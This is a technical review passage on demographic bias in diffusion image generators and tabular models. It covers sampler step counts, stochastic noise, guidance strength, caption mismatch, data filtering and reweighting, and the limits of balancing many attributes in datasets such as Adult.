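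Coarse steps may distort the proportions mainly when combined with errors in the network. Khilar also tested samplers on two artificial groups in 784 dimensions, for which the exact score is known. With 4,000 samples each, all the samplers reproduced the groups' shares to within about 2%.

To test how sensitive the stochastic sampler is to such errors, Khilar weakened EDM's score by multiplying it by a constant at each of the 256 steps. Khilar then measured the imbalance in each run of 2,500 images with the noise-aware classifier.

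| Score multiplied by | Imbalance | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 | 12.9 |
| 0.995 | 0.203 | 13.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.227 | 15.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.393 | 25.4 |

A score that was half a percent too weak raised the imbalance by half, while FID hardly changed. A stochastic sampler uses the score to remove the noise it adds, so a small but constant weakness can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Khilar did not repeat the test with a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise and might be less sensitive to the same error.

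### Faces with and without fresh noise

Hu and Pang made a similar comparison on the face models that Karras and colleagues had trained on FFHQ. They ran two networks with different architectures, each with a deterministic and a stochastic sampler, and generated 50,000 faces with each of the four combinations. The table gives the percentage of faces with each attribute. The same classifiers labeled the real and generated faces.

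| Attribute | Training faces | Network 1: stochastic | Network 1: deterministic | Network 2: stochastic | Network 2: deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 42.25 | 38.28 | 41.44 | 39.27 | 42.02 |
| Smiling | 34.61 | 37.54 | 35.54 | 37.47 | 35.85 |
| Eyeglasses | 29.39 | 26.73 | 27.83 | 26.44 | 27.54 |
| Men | 53.62 | 53.01 | 54.85 | 52.55 | 54.30 |

In both networks, the deterministic sampler matched the training proportions for youth, smiling and eyeglasses more closely than the stochastic sampler did. Its error averaged about 1.1 percentage points across all four attributes, compared with 2.5 for the stochastic sampler. Neither was clearly better for the proportion of men, which was too high with the deterministic sampler and slightly too low with the stochastic one.

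These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between two samplers is about 0.3 points. In both networks, switching from stochastic to deterministic sampling also produced more young people, more men, more eyeglasses and fewer smiles, which suggests that the samplers have a systematic effect.

The sampler may partly be changing how the faces look rather than who appears, because slight changes in apparent age or expression change many labels for graded attributes such as youth and smiling. The stochastic samples also had a somewhat worse FID, 2.87 and 2.85 against 2.47 and 2.57. But sex has few borderline cases, and its proportions still differed by 1.8 points between the two samplers in both networks. That is a large change from a sampler setting for a developer who has balanced a dataset to within a fraction of a point.

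Deterministic sampling can move a model's outputs further from the training proportions than stochastic sampling does, as it did for DDPM in Hu and Pang's CelebA experiments. It can also reduce variety within a group. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained diffusion models on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CelebA and found that a deterministic sampler's outputs clustered in places. In their examples, generated faces share background colour, face direction and gender with their closest neighbours in the deterministic output more often than with their closest neighbours in the stochastic output or the training data.

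Crowding is measured by counting how many other samples lie within a fixed distance of each one. Deterministic output had more samples with unusually many close neighbours than the training data did. The explanation is the score errors at high noise described in the section on training. A deterministic path carries such an error through to the end, while fresh noise gives later steps a chance to correct it. Crowding need not change the group totals, because both sexes could be equally crowded.

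### Deliberately skewed data

Roos and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the training data are deliberately skewed. In one dataset, a version of FFHQ, 95% of the faces labelled young are women and 95% of those labelled old are men. In another, each handwritten digit has its own background colour in 90% of the pictures. They asked the model for a given age or digit and measured how often the output matched the pattern, for example by showing an old man or a zero on red. If the outputs match the pattern more often than the training data do, the model has amplified the bias.

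As the number of sampling steps increased, the share rose from below its level in the data to above it. The changes were small on the face dataset, where Roos and colleagues plotted values between about 93% and 96%, compared with 95% in the data.

The effect of the step count depended on how much fresh noise the sampler added. In the small models that Roos and colleagues trained themselves, the number of steps barely affected the share when the sampler added no noise. In a test with two background colours per digit, the number of steps began to matter only once the noise setting reached about 10. More fresh noise also raised the share at a fixed number of steps. Switching to a sampler with a different noise schedule barely changed the results.

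The sampler's design makes these results harder to interpret. Roos and colleagues used the stochastic sampler by Karras and colleagues, which adds fresh noise at the start of each step. This raises the current noise level by a fraction equal to the noise setting divided by the number of steps, up to a limit of about 41%. Several of the experiments used a setting of 80, at which every run of up to 193 steps reaches that limit. Within that range, doubling the number of steps doubles the number of times noise is added, and each addition still raises the noise level by the same percentage. The apparent effect of finer steps in the small models may therefore come mostly from the extra noise.

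Fresh noise mattered only within a middle range of noise levels. For digits with coloured backgrounds, adding it between σ = 40 and σ = 80, or below σ = 5, had almost no influence on the share. The final background colour became recognisable in unfinished images at about σ = 15. This fits the restart experiments on CIFAR-10. At very high noise, the outcome is not yet determined, so fresh noise has nothing to change, and at low noise, it is too weak to change the outcome. The same range does not apply to faces, because a background colour fills most of the picture and remains recognisable under far more noise than the differences between a man's and a woman's face. Roos and colleagues also caution that the timing may be specific to these digits.

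One proposed explanation is that fresh noise amplifies bias because an image is more likely to jump from the rare group to the common one than the reverse. This is true of individual images, but the totals stay the same when the score is exact, as the example of the 1,000 images showed. The explanation therefore also requires an error, such as a score that already favours the common group more than the data do.

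### Portraits of lawyers

The most striking result came from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Roos and colleagues kept the network and the prompt, "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the same and varied only the number of steps in a deterministic sampler, from 6 to 250. As the number of steps increased, the share of portraits showing the stereotypical male lawyer rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share showing women therefore fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of its highest value.

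Chance does not plausibly explain the 3.8-point difference. The number of portraits used for each figure fell from 5,990 at 6 steps to 673 at 250, because longer runs take more compute, but the standard error was below half a percentage point at both ends.

A more serious concern is that Roos and colleagues discarded portraits without a clearly visible face. At 20 steps, 6,045 portraits remained when the sampler added no fresh noise and 3,212 when it added a high level of noise, and they attribute the difference partly to this filter. If the filter rejected more portraits of men than of women at low step counts, it would exaggerate the trend. However, a score for how much people like the images stopped improving after relatively few steps, while the share of men kept rising, so the later part of the rise is unlikely to be a side effect of clearer pictures.

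This experiment shows that a published figure for a model's gender bias is incomplete without the sampler settings. Audits at 10 and 200 steps could report different numbers of women and both be correct. The experiment cannot show whether Stable Diffusion amplified the gender imbalance in its training data, because nobody knows what share of men to expect for this prompt. The captions in the training data are longer and more specific than the request for a lawyer.

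### Why coarse sampling can add or remove a skew

Khilar's coarse stochastic sampler made a nearly balanced output less balanced, whereas using few sampling steps made the skewed output in Roos and colleagues' study more balanced. Both results may occur because a coarse sampler makes errors that move the output away from the distribution the network learned. Almost any such error will reduce the skew if that distribution is heavily skewed, or introduce skew if it is balanced.

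A simple formula makes the idea concrete. Suppose the network learned a share p for a group, and the sampler sends a fraction r of the images astray. If a fraction a of these stray images ends up in the group, its share of the output is

(1 − r)·p + r·a

If r = 5% and a = 60%, the same sampler error changes a learned share of 95% to 93.3%, which looks like a reduction in bias, and a learned share of 50% to 50.5%, which looks like a new bias.

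Roos and colleagues similarly suspect that long early steps steer images away from the learned distribution and that later steps bring them back through rarer outcomes. They also argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to what the network has learned. On this view, the 98.7% figure for lawyers is closer to Stable Diffusion's real tendency than the 94.9% figure, which is partly due to numerical error.

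No experiment has tested this interpretation directly, and it has exceptions. In the example with 90% of the data at +1, coarse deterministic steps increased the majority's share to 95% or more, so errors can favour the larger group even when the data are already skewed. The interpretation also does not explain why many steps led to shares above those in the data. That would require the network to have learned a stronger pattern than the data contain, or some other part of the sampler to strengthen the pattern. To test the interpretation directly, researchers could train one network on balanced faces and another on skewed faces, then run both with the same series of step counts while keeping the total fresh noise constant.

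Coarse sampling is an unreliable way to reduce bias because the size and direction of its errors depend on the network and the groups, and a setting that helps with one attribute may harm another. Roos and colleagues consider the sampler a promising place to intervene, but report that changing its settings reduced the bias without removing it. Samplers modified specifically to reach a target share are a separate case, covered in a later section.

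### Guidance strength

Guidance makes the sampler aim for a different distribution, as the first section explained. The guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of

p(image | prompt) · p(prompt | image)ʷ

up to a constant factor. As w rises, images that fit the prompt especially well gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose 60% of a dataset's pictures of doctors show men, while men and women are equally common in the dataset as a whole. A picture of a man is then 1.5 times as likely as a picture of a woman to show a doctor. At w = 3, guidance multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5³, which raises the share of men from 60% to about 84%. This calculation assumes that sex is the only feature that affects how well a picture fits the prompt. A real sampler also does not reproduce this distribution exactly, because the guided scores at different noise levels do not belong to a single noising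 process.

Balancing the pictures of doctors would not necessarily solve the problem. Guidance compares the pictures for a prompt with all the others, so its effect depends on the make-up of the whole dataset. If the pictures of doctors are half men and half women but 60% of all pictures show men, a picture of a woman is more likely than a picture of a man to show a doctor. The same calculation at w = 3 then gives only 23% men.

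Experiments by Roos and colleagues on skewed data support the basic mechanism. The share of images following the pattern rose with guidance strength, both for digits with coloured backgrounds and for faces with linked age and gender. This share could be below that in the data at low strength but was above it at high strength. With one deterministic sampler, the share also rose with guidance but did not change with the number of steps, which separates the effect of guidance from that of step count. Roos and colleagues did not vary guidance in Stable Diffusion, so the size of the effect for a prompt such as "lawyer" remains open.

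Stronger guidance does not amplify every association. In the version with ten digits, the backgrounds for zero to five are pure colours such as red and yellow, while the background for nine is grey. At a strength of 12, guidance strengthened the link between zero to five and their colours, but grey backgrounds disappeared even when Roos and colleagues asked for a nine. Grey is the average of the other colours, and guidance pushes images away from the average. The researchers therefore used a version with only two digits, on red and green, for their main measurements.

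The guidance calculation for the digits is flawed because it uses a plain average of the scores for all digits in place of the score without a prompt. The correct average gives more weight to the digits that the noisy image resembles, so the two averages agree at high noise but diverge as the digit becomes recognisable. The background colour forms early, so the main trend probably holds, but the exact values apply only to guidance computed with the plain average.

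### Restoring faces from small images

Some programs use a diffusion model to add detail to an existing picture instead of making a new one. In place of the ordinary sampler, they use an algorithm that combines what the model learned about faces with the evidence in a blurry or low-resolution input. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such algorithms benefit from balanced training data.

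The researchers trained each of five systems twice, once on FairFace and once on a subset of it they named UnfairFace. FairFace has about 87,000 faces in seven racial groups of roughly equal size. UnfairFace has about 20,000 faces, more than 80% of them labelled White. Two of the systems, DDRM and Posterior Sampling, use scores learned from noisy images. DDRM runs a diffusion process in about 20 steps, and Posterior Sampling follows the learned score while adding fresh noise. The other three, PULSE, pSp and a version of pSp designed to be fairer, use GANs.

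In the main test, each system enlarged 1,400 faces, 200 from each group, from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. In a second test, Laszkiewicz and colleagues used inputs of only 4 by 4 pixels, made by averaging many faces. These inputs contain almost no information about race. The table gives the largest difference, in percentage points, between any group's share of the outputs and an equal share of 14.3%. The two versions of pSp always return the same output for the same input, so the second test does not apply to them.

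| System | Ordinary inputs: UnfairFace | Ordinary inputs: FairFace | Uninformative inputs: UnfairFace | Uninformative inputs: FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRM | 41 | 6 | 80 | 9 |
| Posterior Sampling | 10 | 8 | 57 | 11 |
| PULSE | 29 | 11 | 83 | 49 |
| pSp | 24 | 10 | – | – |
| Fairer pSp | 24 | 6 | – | – |

The benefit of balanced data varied widely between samplers. DDRM went from the worst result on ordinary inputs to one of the two best, while Posterior Sampling barely changed. DDRM's restored face had a different race label from the original in 68% of cases after training on UnfairFace and in 36% after training on FairFace. For Posterior Sampling, the figures were 33% and 31%.

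Posterior Sampling was stable largely because its inputs contained information about race. When they contained little, it too depended heavily on the training data, with a largest difference of 57 points after training on UnfairFace and 11 after training on FairFace. Its network had evidently learned the skew, but on ordinary inputs the algorithm followed the input image more closely, so the skew had less influence on the result. An ordinary image generator starts from pure noise, so it has no input image to reduce that influence.

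All of the systems failed a statistical test for equal shares, even after training on the balanced FairFace dataset. With this training and uninformative inputs, DDRM and Posterior Sampling came close to equal shares for most groups but still generated far too few Black faces. PULSE generated no faces labelled White, and most of its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic.

Some of the improvement with FairFace may come from its size rather than its balance, since it is more than four times as large as UnfairFace. Some of the remaining imbalance may come from errors by the race classifier, which is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace. Laszkiewicz and colleagues selected test faces that the classifier had labelled correctly, but it can still mislabel the restored versions.

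The systems also use different networks, so the difference between DDRM and Posterior Sampling cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone. Running both algorithms on one network, trained on balanced and skewed sets of the same size, would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network.

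## Why overall balance is not balance for each prompt

A dataset can contain equally many men and women and still be heavily skewed in every category. An example is BFFHQ, the skewed version of FFHQ that Roos and colleagues used, with 95% women among the young faces and 95% men among the old. (One figure caption in the paper gives 99.5% instead.) With 500 faces of each age, the counts would be:

| | Women | Men | Total |
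|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Old | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

An unconditional model that reproduced this dataset perfectly would generate women in 50% of its images, but a conditional model that did the same would generate women in only 5% of its images when a user asked for an old person.

The share of women among all outputs is an average of the shares for the individual prompts, weighted by how often users enter each one:

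overall share = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + …

Here r is a prompt's share of all requests and p is the share of women among its outputs. Many combinations of skewed p values give an overall share of 50%. The overall share also depends on what users request. If 80% of requests were for old people, the perfect BFFHQ model would generate 23% women. If every p is 50%, the overall share is 50% whatever users request.

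*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) found skews that cancel in this way in LAION-5B, the web collection of captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. Among about 1.83 million of its pictures, covering 150 occupations, women were the majority in 64 occupations and men in 86. The average across occupations was within four percentage points of an even split, but only about 5% of the occupations were nearly balanced.

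Users ask a text-to-image model for "a lawyer" or "a CEO", so its training data would have to be balanced for every description they might use, not only for occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in an earlier LAION collection by apparent sex and race. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole collection. Adding more pictures of Middle Eastern people would not remove that link if the new captions contained crime-related words just as often.

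### Detailed captions and short prompts

Balancing the pictures for each occupation may still not be enough, because the captions in the training data differ from the prompts that people type. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this mismatch in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four short prompts and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They measured amplification as

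|G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, T was 25% and G was 10%, which gives an amplification of 15 points.

The comparison was misleading because about 60% of the captions stated the person's sex, whereas the prompts never did. Captions tended to mention sex when it was unusual for the job, doing so for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. The mechanic pictures whose captions did not mention sex therefore showed a higher share of men than mechanic pictures overall. Among such pictures of engineers, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's output.

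Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

| Training captions used | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those that do not mention sex | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
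| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar and without mention of sex | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Caption mismatch therefore accounts for about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Using the training captions as prompts reduced the average to 0.68 points, but many of those captions specified the person's sex, which made the test easier. For captions that did not specify it, amplification was 2.05 points.

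The same mismatch could undermine a balanced dataset. Suppose a developer collects equally many pictures of male and female mechanics, with captions that mention sex as often as the existing ones do. Women would then make up 31% of the pictures whose captions don't mention sex. To raise that share to 50%, the developer would need women in 69% of all the mechanic pictures. Rewriting the captions would be simpler, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest making captions more like real prompts to reduce amplification.

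Even small changes in a prompt's wording can change the gender balance of the outputs. In the same study, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. A dataset balanced for the word "attorney" could therefore still give skewed results for both prompts.

Friedrich and colleagues reported more amplification. Stable Diffusion 1.5 strengthened the skew in LAION-5B for 56% of occupations, kept it within four points for 22% and weakened it for 22%. But they selected training pictures by how well each matched the prompt, regardless of its caption, so some of the amplification may come from the same mismatch. They also generated only 250 images per occupation. With a true share of 50%, chance alone would move the measured share by more than four points about a fifth of the time.

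### How much the training data predicts

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and output across far more descriptions. They searched LAION-400M captions for about 2,300 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the matching pictures that showed only women or only men. They compared this with the share of women in up to 100 images per word from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, which were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B.

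A straight-line fit explained 64% of the variance between words for one version and 63% for the other. This is strong evidence that the models' skew for each description follows the data's skew for that description. Predictions for individual words are still rough, with a typical error of about 60% of the standard deviation between words. A curved fit explained only one to three percentage points more of the variance. The remaining variance may come from mismatched captions, indirect associations between words, or the model itself.

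The fit does not test whether balanced data would give balanced images. A straight line would fit just as well if a model's images for every description were 10 percentage points more male than the data, or if the model increased every skew by half. The study also did not change any training data, and its results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who were not White.

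### The part played by the text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text half of CLIP as their text encoder, which OpenAI trained on a separate, private collection of pictures and captions. Stable Diffusion's developers kept the encoder unchanged while they trained the image network, so balancing LAION would not change any associations in the encoder.

With unlimited data, those associations would not matter as long as the encoder gave each description its own set of numbers, because the image network could learn the correct share of women for each one. Real networks are trained on few examples of many descriptions, so they have to generalise from captions with similar numbers. If the encoder places "CEO" close to "businessman", pictures of businessmen can influence the output for "CEO", even when the pictures of CEOs are balanced.

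Friedrich and colleagues found associations of this kind in CLIP. They measured how much closer CLIP's embeddings of pictures of men were to those of engineering than to those of caregiving, then did the same for pictures of women. The results for men and women differed by 0.57 standard deviations, and by 0.63 when the comparison was between science and the arts. This evidence is indirect because the test used CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the text encoder's effect from that of the image-generating network, partly because CLIP's training data is private.

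### Filtering and reweighting at OpenAI

Developers can also accidentally make a skew worse when they clean a dataset. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports this effect after the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and a second on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version already produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

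The filter had reduced the number of captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 47.8% of their combined total afterwards. An overall shift of about two percentage points thus accompanied a visible change for one prompt. OpenAI suggests that the data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter itself may have been biased.

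To undo the damage, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed too often. It trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that a picture came from the unfiltered collection instead of the filtered one, then multiplied the picture's training loss by

P/(1 − P)

A picture with P = 0.8 counts four times. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture without learning exactly which ones the filter rejected. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. OpenAI then trained the filtered model further on the weighted data, and its outputs for the problem prompts became much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

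This repair restored the original proportions, including the surplus of male CEOs, which OpenAI left outside the scope of the work. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for the next model and relied more on specific ones, partly because the broad filters had removed too many pictures of women.

### Balancing the data behind CLIP

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the original skews. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, most on a billion image-text pairs. They use "representation bias" for a skew in the overall shares and "association bias" for a link between a group and an occupation.

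Their method looks for a weight q for each example that removes both. Let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if the example concerns a given occupation and 0 otherwise. The averages over the dataset must then satisfy

E[q(s − π)] ≈ 0

E[q(s − π)y] ≈ 0 for every occupation

With π = ½, each woman adds half her weight to the sum and each man subtracts half of his. The first condition makes the total weights of men and women equal across the dataset, and the second makes them equal within each occupation. With 62 occupations, there are 63 conditions instead of one. The researchers used the weights to decide which examples to keep, and kept about 90% of the data.

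Balancing reduced both kinds of bias but left much of the association bias in place. One test gave a newer model of the same type a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and the model picked the one with a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, it picked one sex about 69% of the time without balancing and 65% with it. Tests on two other sets of pictures showed similarly modest gains.

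This model's training data was also balanced for objects such as computers and briefcases, which might link an occupation to one sex indirectly. In the earlier experiments, adding such conditions improved the overall balance but weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the method could not meet all the conditions at once. Balancing only for sex and occupation might therefore have worked better in this test.

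Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely removed a model's overall skew toward one sex. Its links between sex and occupation changed only gradually, in proportion to the share of training that used balanced data, whether that share came first or last. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected data, is therefore a better remedy for overall skew than for these links. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

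Balancing reduced quality only slightly. It improved object recognition but made it harder to match pictures with captions, because it removed many pictures of people. With stricter selection of training data and the newer model, both abilities improved slightly.

These experiments did not include image generators, so the fine-tuning result may not carry over to them. If it does, fine-tuning on balanced faces would correct the outputs for "a person" sooner than those for "a lawyer". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* that retraining all of a large image generator is very expensive, and that retraining even a small part can damage its ability to draw other things. Strong guidance could also skew the output for a prompt whose training pictures are balanced.

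### How recent image generators behave

Recent audits still find large skews. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 20 occupations. Ten of the occupations have historically employed mostly men, and ten mostly women. The table gives the share of men across all the images and how far the occupations were, on average, from an even split.

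| Model | Men, all occupations | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came closer than version 1.5 to drawing equal numbers of men and women overall, but its results for individual occupations were no closer to 50%. The overall figure improved because the model drew more women in the ten traditionally female occupations, where the share of men fell to 45%. Men still made up 95% in the other ten. The skews also did not simply match those in the workforce. Stable Diffusion XL drew women in 31% of its pictures of hair stylists, although 92% of hair stylists in the United States are women.

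Results for a single prompt can differ sharply between studies. Kim and colleagues report that nearly 100% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of CEOs showed women, compared with about 3% for version 1.5. Gupta and Brown's totals imply that at least half of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's CEOs were men. The studies used different classifiers, and Gupta and Brown averaged over five wordings of the prompt. Either of these could contribute to the difference in results.

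Commercial systems are also far from balanced. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four general prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image in January 2026, generating 400 images per prompt with each system. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
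| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

An auditor who tested GPT Image 1.5 with only the prompts "a person" and "someone" would have found 45.6% men and might have called the system nearly balanced. About 96% of the faces from each system were classified as White. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the results cannot be traced to the training data and may have been affected by hidden changes to the prompts.

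Other generators also produce skewed outputs. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found systematic gender and ethnic bias for occupations across five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev. Asking for diversity in the prompt helps some models more than others. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that it changed the outputs of Google's Imagen 4 strongly and those of DALL·E 3 only a little, while Grok-2 Image often produced uniform groups of a different kind.

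Changing the scene does not reliably weaken a link between an occupation and a group. For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 images of people in 92 roles with four models. Some prompts named only the role, some added a fitting place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity. In Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, every dancer was a woman in all three conditions. FLUX.1 scored much lower on the study's measure of consistency, but small variations lower that measure steeply. A model would get the same low score if 98.5% of its pictures of dancers showed women and that share varied by four percentage points between conditions.

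Because these links persist, balancing may not require a separate balanced set for every place. If a skew is tied mainly to the word "dancer", balancing the pictures of dancers might also correct the skew for "a dancer in a supermarket". But this may not always work, since adding "at work" to the attorney prompts was enough to change which sex was in the majority.

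## Why balancing many attributes at once runs out of data

Balancing sex within every occupation is harder than balancing it overall, and developers may want to balance race, age and marital status as well. Hu and Pang warn that collecting enough data for several attributes is complicated and may be impossible. Their example is a dataset with equal numbers of married, never-married and divorced people.

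Those three statuses are the easy ones to balance. Hu and Pang's datasets include Adult, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996). Researchers use it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult has seven marital statuses, and YData's *census report* (2025) counts how many of the training file's 32,561 records have each one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts.

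| Marital status | Records | Share | Copies needed to match the largest group | Loss weight for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married, civilian spouse | 14,976 | 46.0% | 1 | 0.31 |
| Never married | 10,683 | 32.8% | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Divorced | 4,443 | 13.6% | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| Separated | 1,025 | 3.1% | 15 | 4.5 |
| Widowed | 993 | 3.0% | 15 | 4.7 |
| Married, spouse absent | 418 | 1.3% | 36 | 11 |
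| Married, spouse in the armed forces | 23 | 0.07% | 651 | 202 |

Balancing only the first three statuses would leave 13,329 records, or 41% of the file. Balancing all seven would leave 161 records, 23 for each status.

The rest of Adult is a test file, a random third of the records according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. If spouses of armed forces members are equally common there, the full dataset has about 35 of them, and a balanced subset would have about 240 records. Hu and Pang put these spouses at 0.06% of the part of the data they used. At that rate, the balanced subset would have about 205 records.

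Random sampling is a slow way to find more records this rare. If they make up 0.06% of the data, finding 5,000 takes about 8.3 million records, or 7.1 million at the slightly higher share in the training file. A balanced dataset would use 35,000 of the 8.3 million records and leave out more than 99%.

### How quickly the cells multiply

A cell is a group with one particular value for each attribute, such as divorced Black women. Three rules give the cost of balancing every cell:

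number of cells = product of the numbers of values

largest balanced subset = number of cells × size of the smallest cell

expected number of random draws = records needed per cell / share of the rarest cell

The third rule gives the number of draws needed to fill the rarest cell. Filling all the cells takes somewhat more draws if others are almost as rare.

In the Adult dataset, marital status, sex and race together make 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 cells. Ten of these cells are for spouses of armed forces members, and the training file has only 23 such people, so at least one cell has two people or fewer. A balanced subset needs the same number of records from every cell, so it can have at most 2 × 70 = 140 records. The two rarest races make up 1.8% of the file, so the expected number of people of those races among the 23 spouses is only 0.4. Those races account for four of the ten cells, so at least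 one cell probably has no one in it, which would leave the balanced subset empty.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports 41 countries of origin in the Adult dataset. Adding country of origin as an attribute would raise the number of cells to 2,870, with an average of 17 records in each.

Merging attribute values keeps the cells larger. *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) reduces sex, race, age and marital status in the Adult dataset to two values each. Marital status, for example, becomes "married" or "not married". The table gives the size of the smallest cell for any choice of one to four of these attributes, and the size of the resulting balanced subset.

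| Attributes combined | Cells | Average cell | Smallest cell | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24,421 | 7,080 | 14,160 |
| 2 | 4 | 12,210 | 2,511 | 10,044 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,105 | 521 | 4,168 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,052 | 228 | 3,648 |

Even with only two values per attribute, balancing all four discards more than 92% of the data. Merging values also hides imbalances inside the merged groups. For example, a "not married" group that combines never-married, divorced, separated and widowed people is only about 6% widowed in the training file. A model trained on equal numbers of married and unmarried people could still generate very few widowed people.

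Balancing each attribute separately is easier. For marital status, sex and race, it requires meeting 11 independent conditions instead of 69. But it allows the kind of dataset described in the previous section, in which men and women are equally common overall but nearly all the old people are men.

### Combinations that hardly exist

More data fills an empty cell only if the people it describes exist and the dataset can record them. Widowed teenagers are a borderline case. The Adult dataset's training file has 1,657 people aged 17 to 19 and 993 widowed people of all ages. If age and widowhood were unrelated, about 51 of the teenagers would be widowed. The real number must be far lower, because most widowed people are old. Multiplying the share of teenagers by the share of widowed people therefore badly underestimates how much data is needed to fill this cell.

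Some combinations of attributes are empty by definition. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduces newer datasets based on US surveys, lists a single code for people who have never married and people under 15, so the data cannot record a 14-year-old as divorced, even if they are. The older Adult dataset has a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Balancing sex among husbands would make no sense there, because the census definitions used in 1994 counted only men as husbands.

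In other cases, the people exist but the dataset has none of them. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (2019) found no single women in the German credit dataset, a standard collection of loan applicants. The paper recommends collecting more data first, but notes that if a subgroup does not exist in the population, this cannot help, and suggests considering fairness for individuals instead of groups.

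Combinations of attributes with almost no examples are common. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) lists two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under in the German credit data, and ten men in their sixties of "Other" race in the Adult dataset. A balanced dataset built around only two men would depend heavily on who those two were.

Small samples also lose groups by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divided the Adult dataset by race, sex, four age bands and US or foreign origin, and drew training sets of 4,522 records. On average, a training set contained about 228 subgroups. This count appears to include broader subgroups such as "women under 25", which would make 269 subgroups possible.

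### What happens to rare values left unbalanced

Hu and Pang trained TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, on the Adult dataset without balancing it. They could count the groups directly in the generated records, without classifier error.

| Race in Adult | Training data | Generated records | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.34% | 88.15% | +3% |
| Black | 9.64% | 8.88% | −8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.21% | 1.90% | −41% |
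| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.98% | 0.62% | −37% |
| Other | 0.83% | 0.45% | −46% |

Every group except the largest made up a smaller share of the generated records than of the training data. If Hu and Pang measured these shares on 50,000 records, as they did their quality scores, the "Other" group had about 225 records instead of the 415 that would have matched its share of the training data. Sampling chance cannot explain a gap that large, although another training run might give a somewhat different result. The share of people married to members of the armed forces fell from 0.06% to 0.01%, or from about 30 in 50,000 records to 5.

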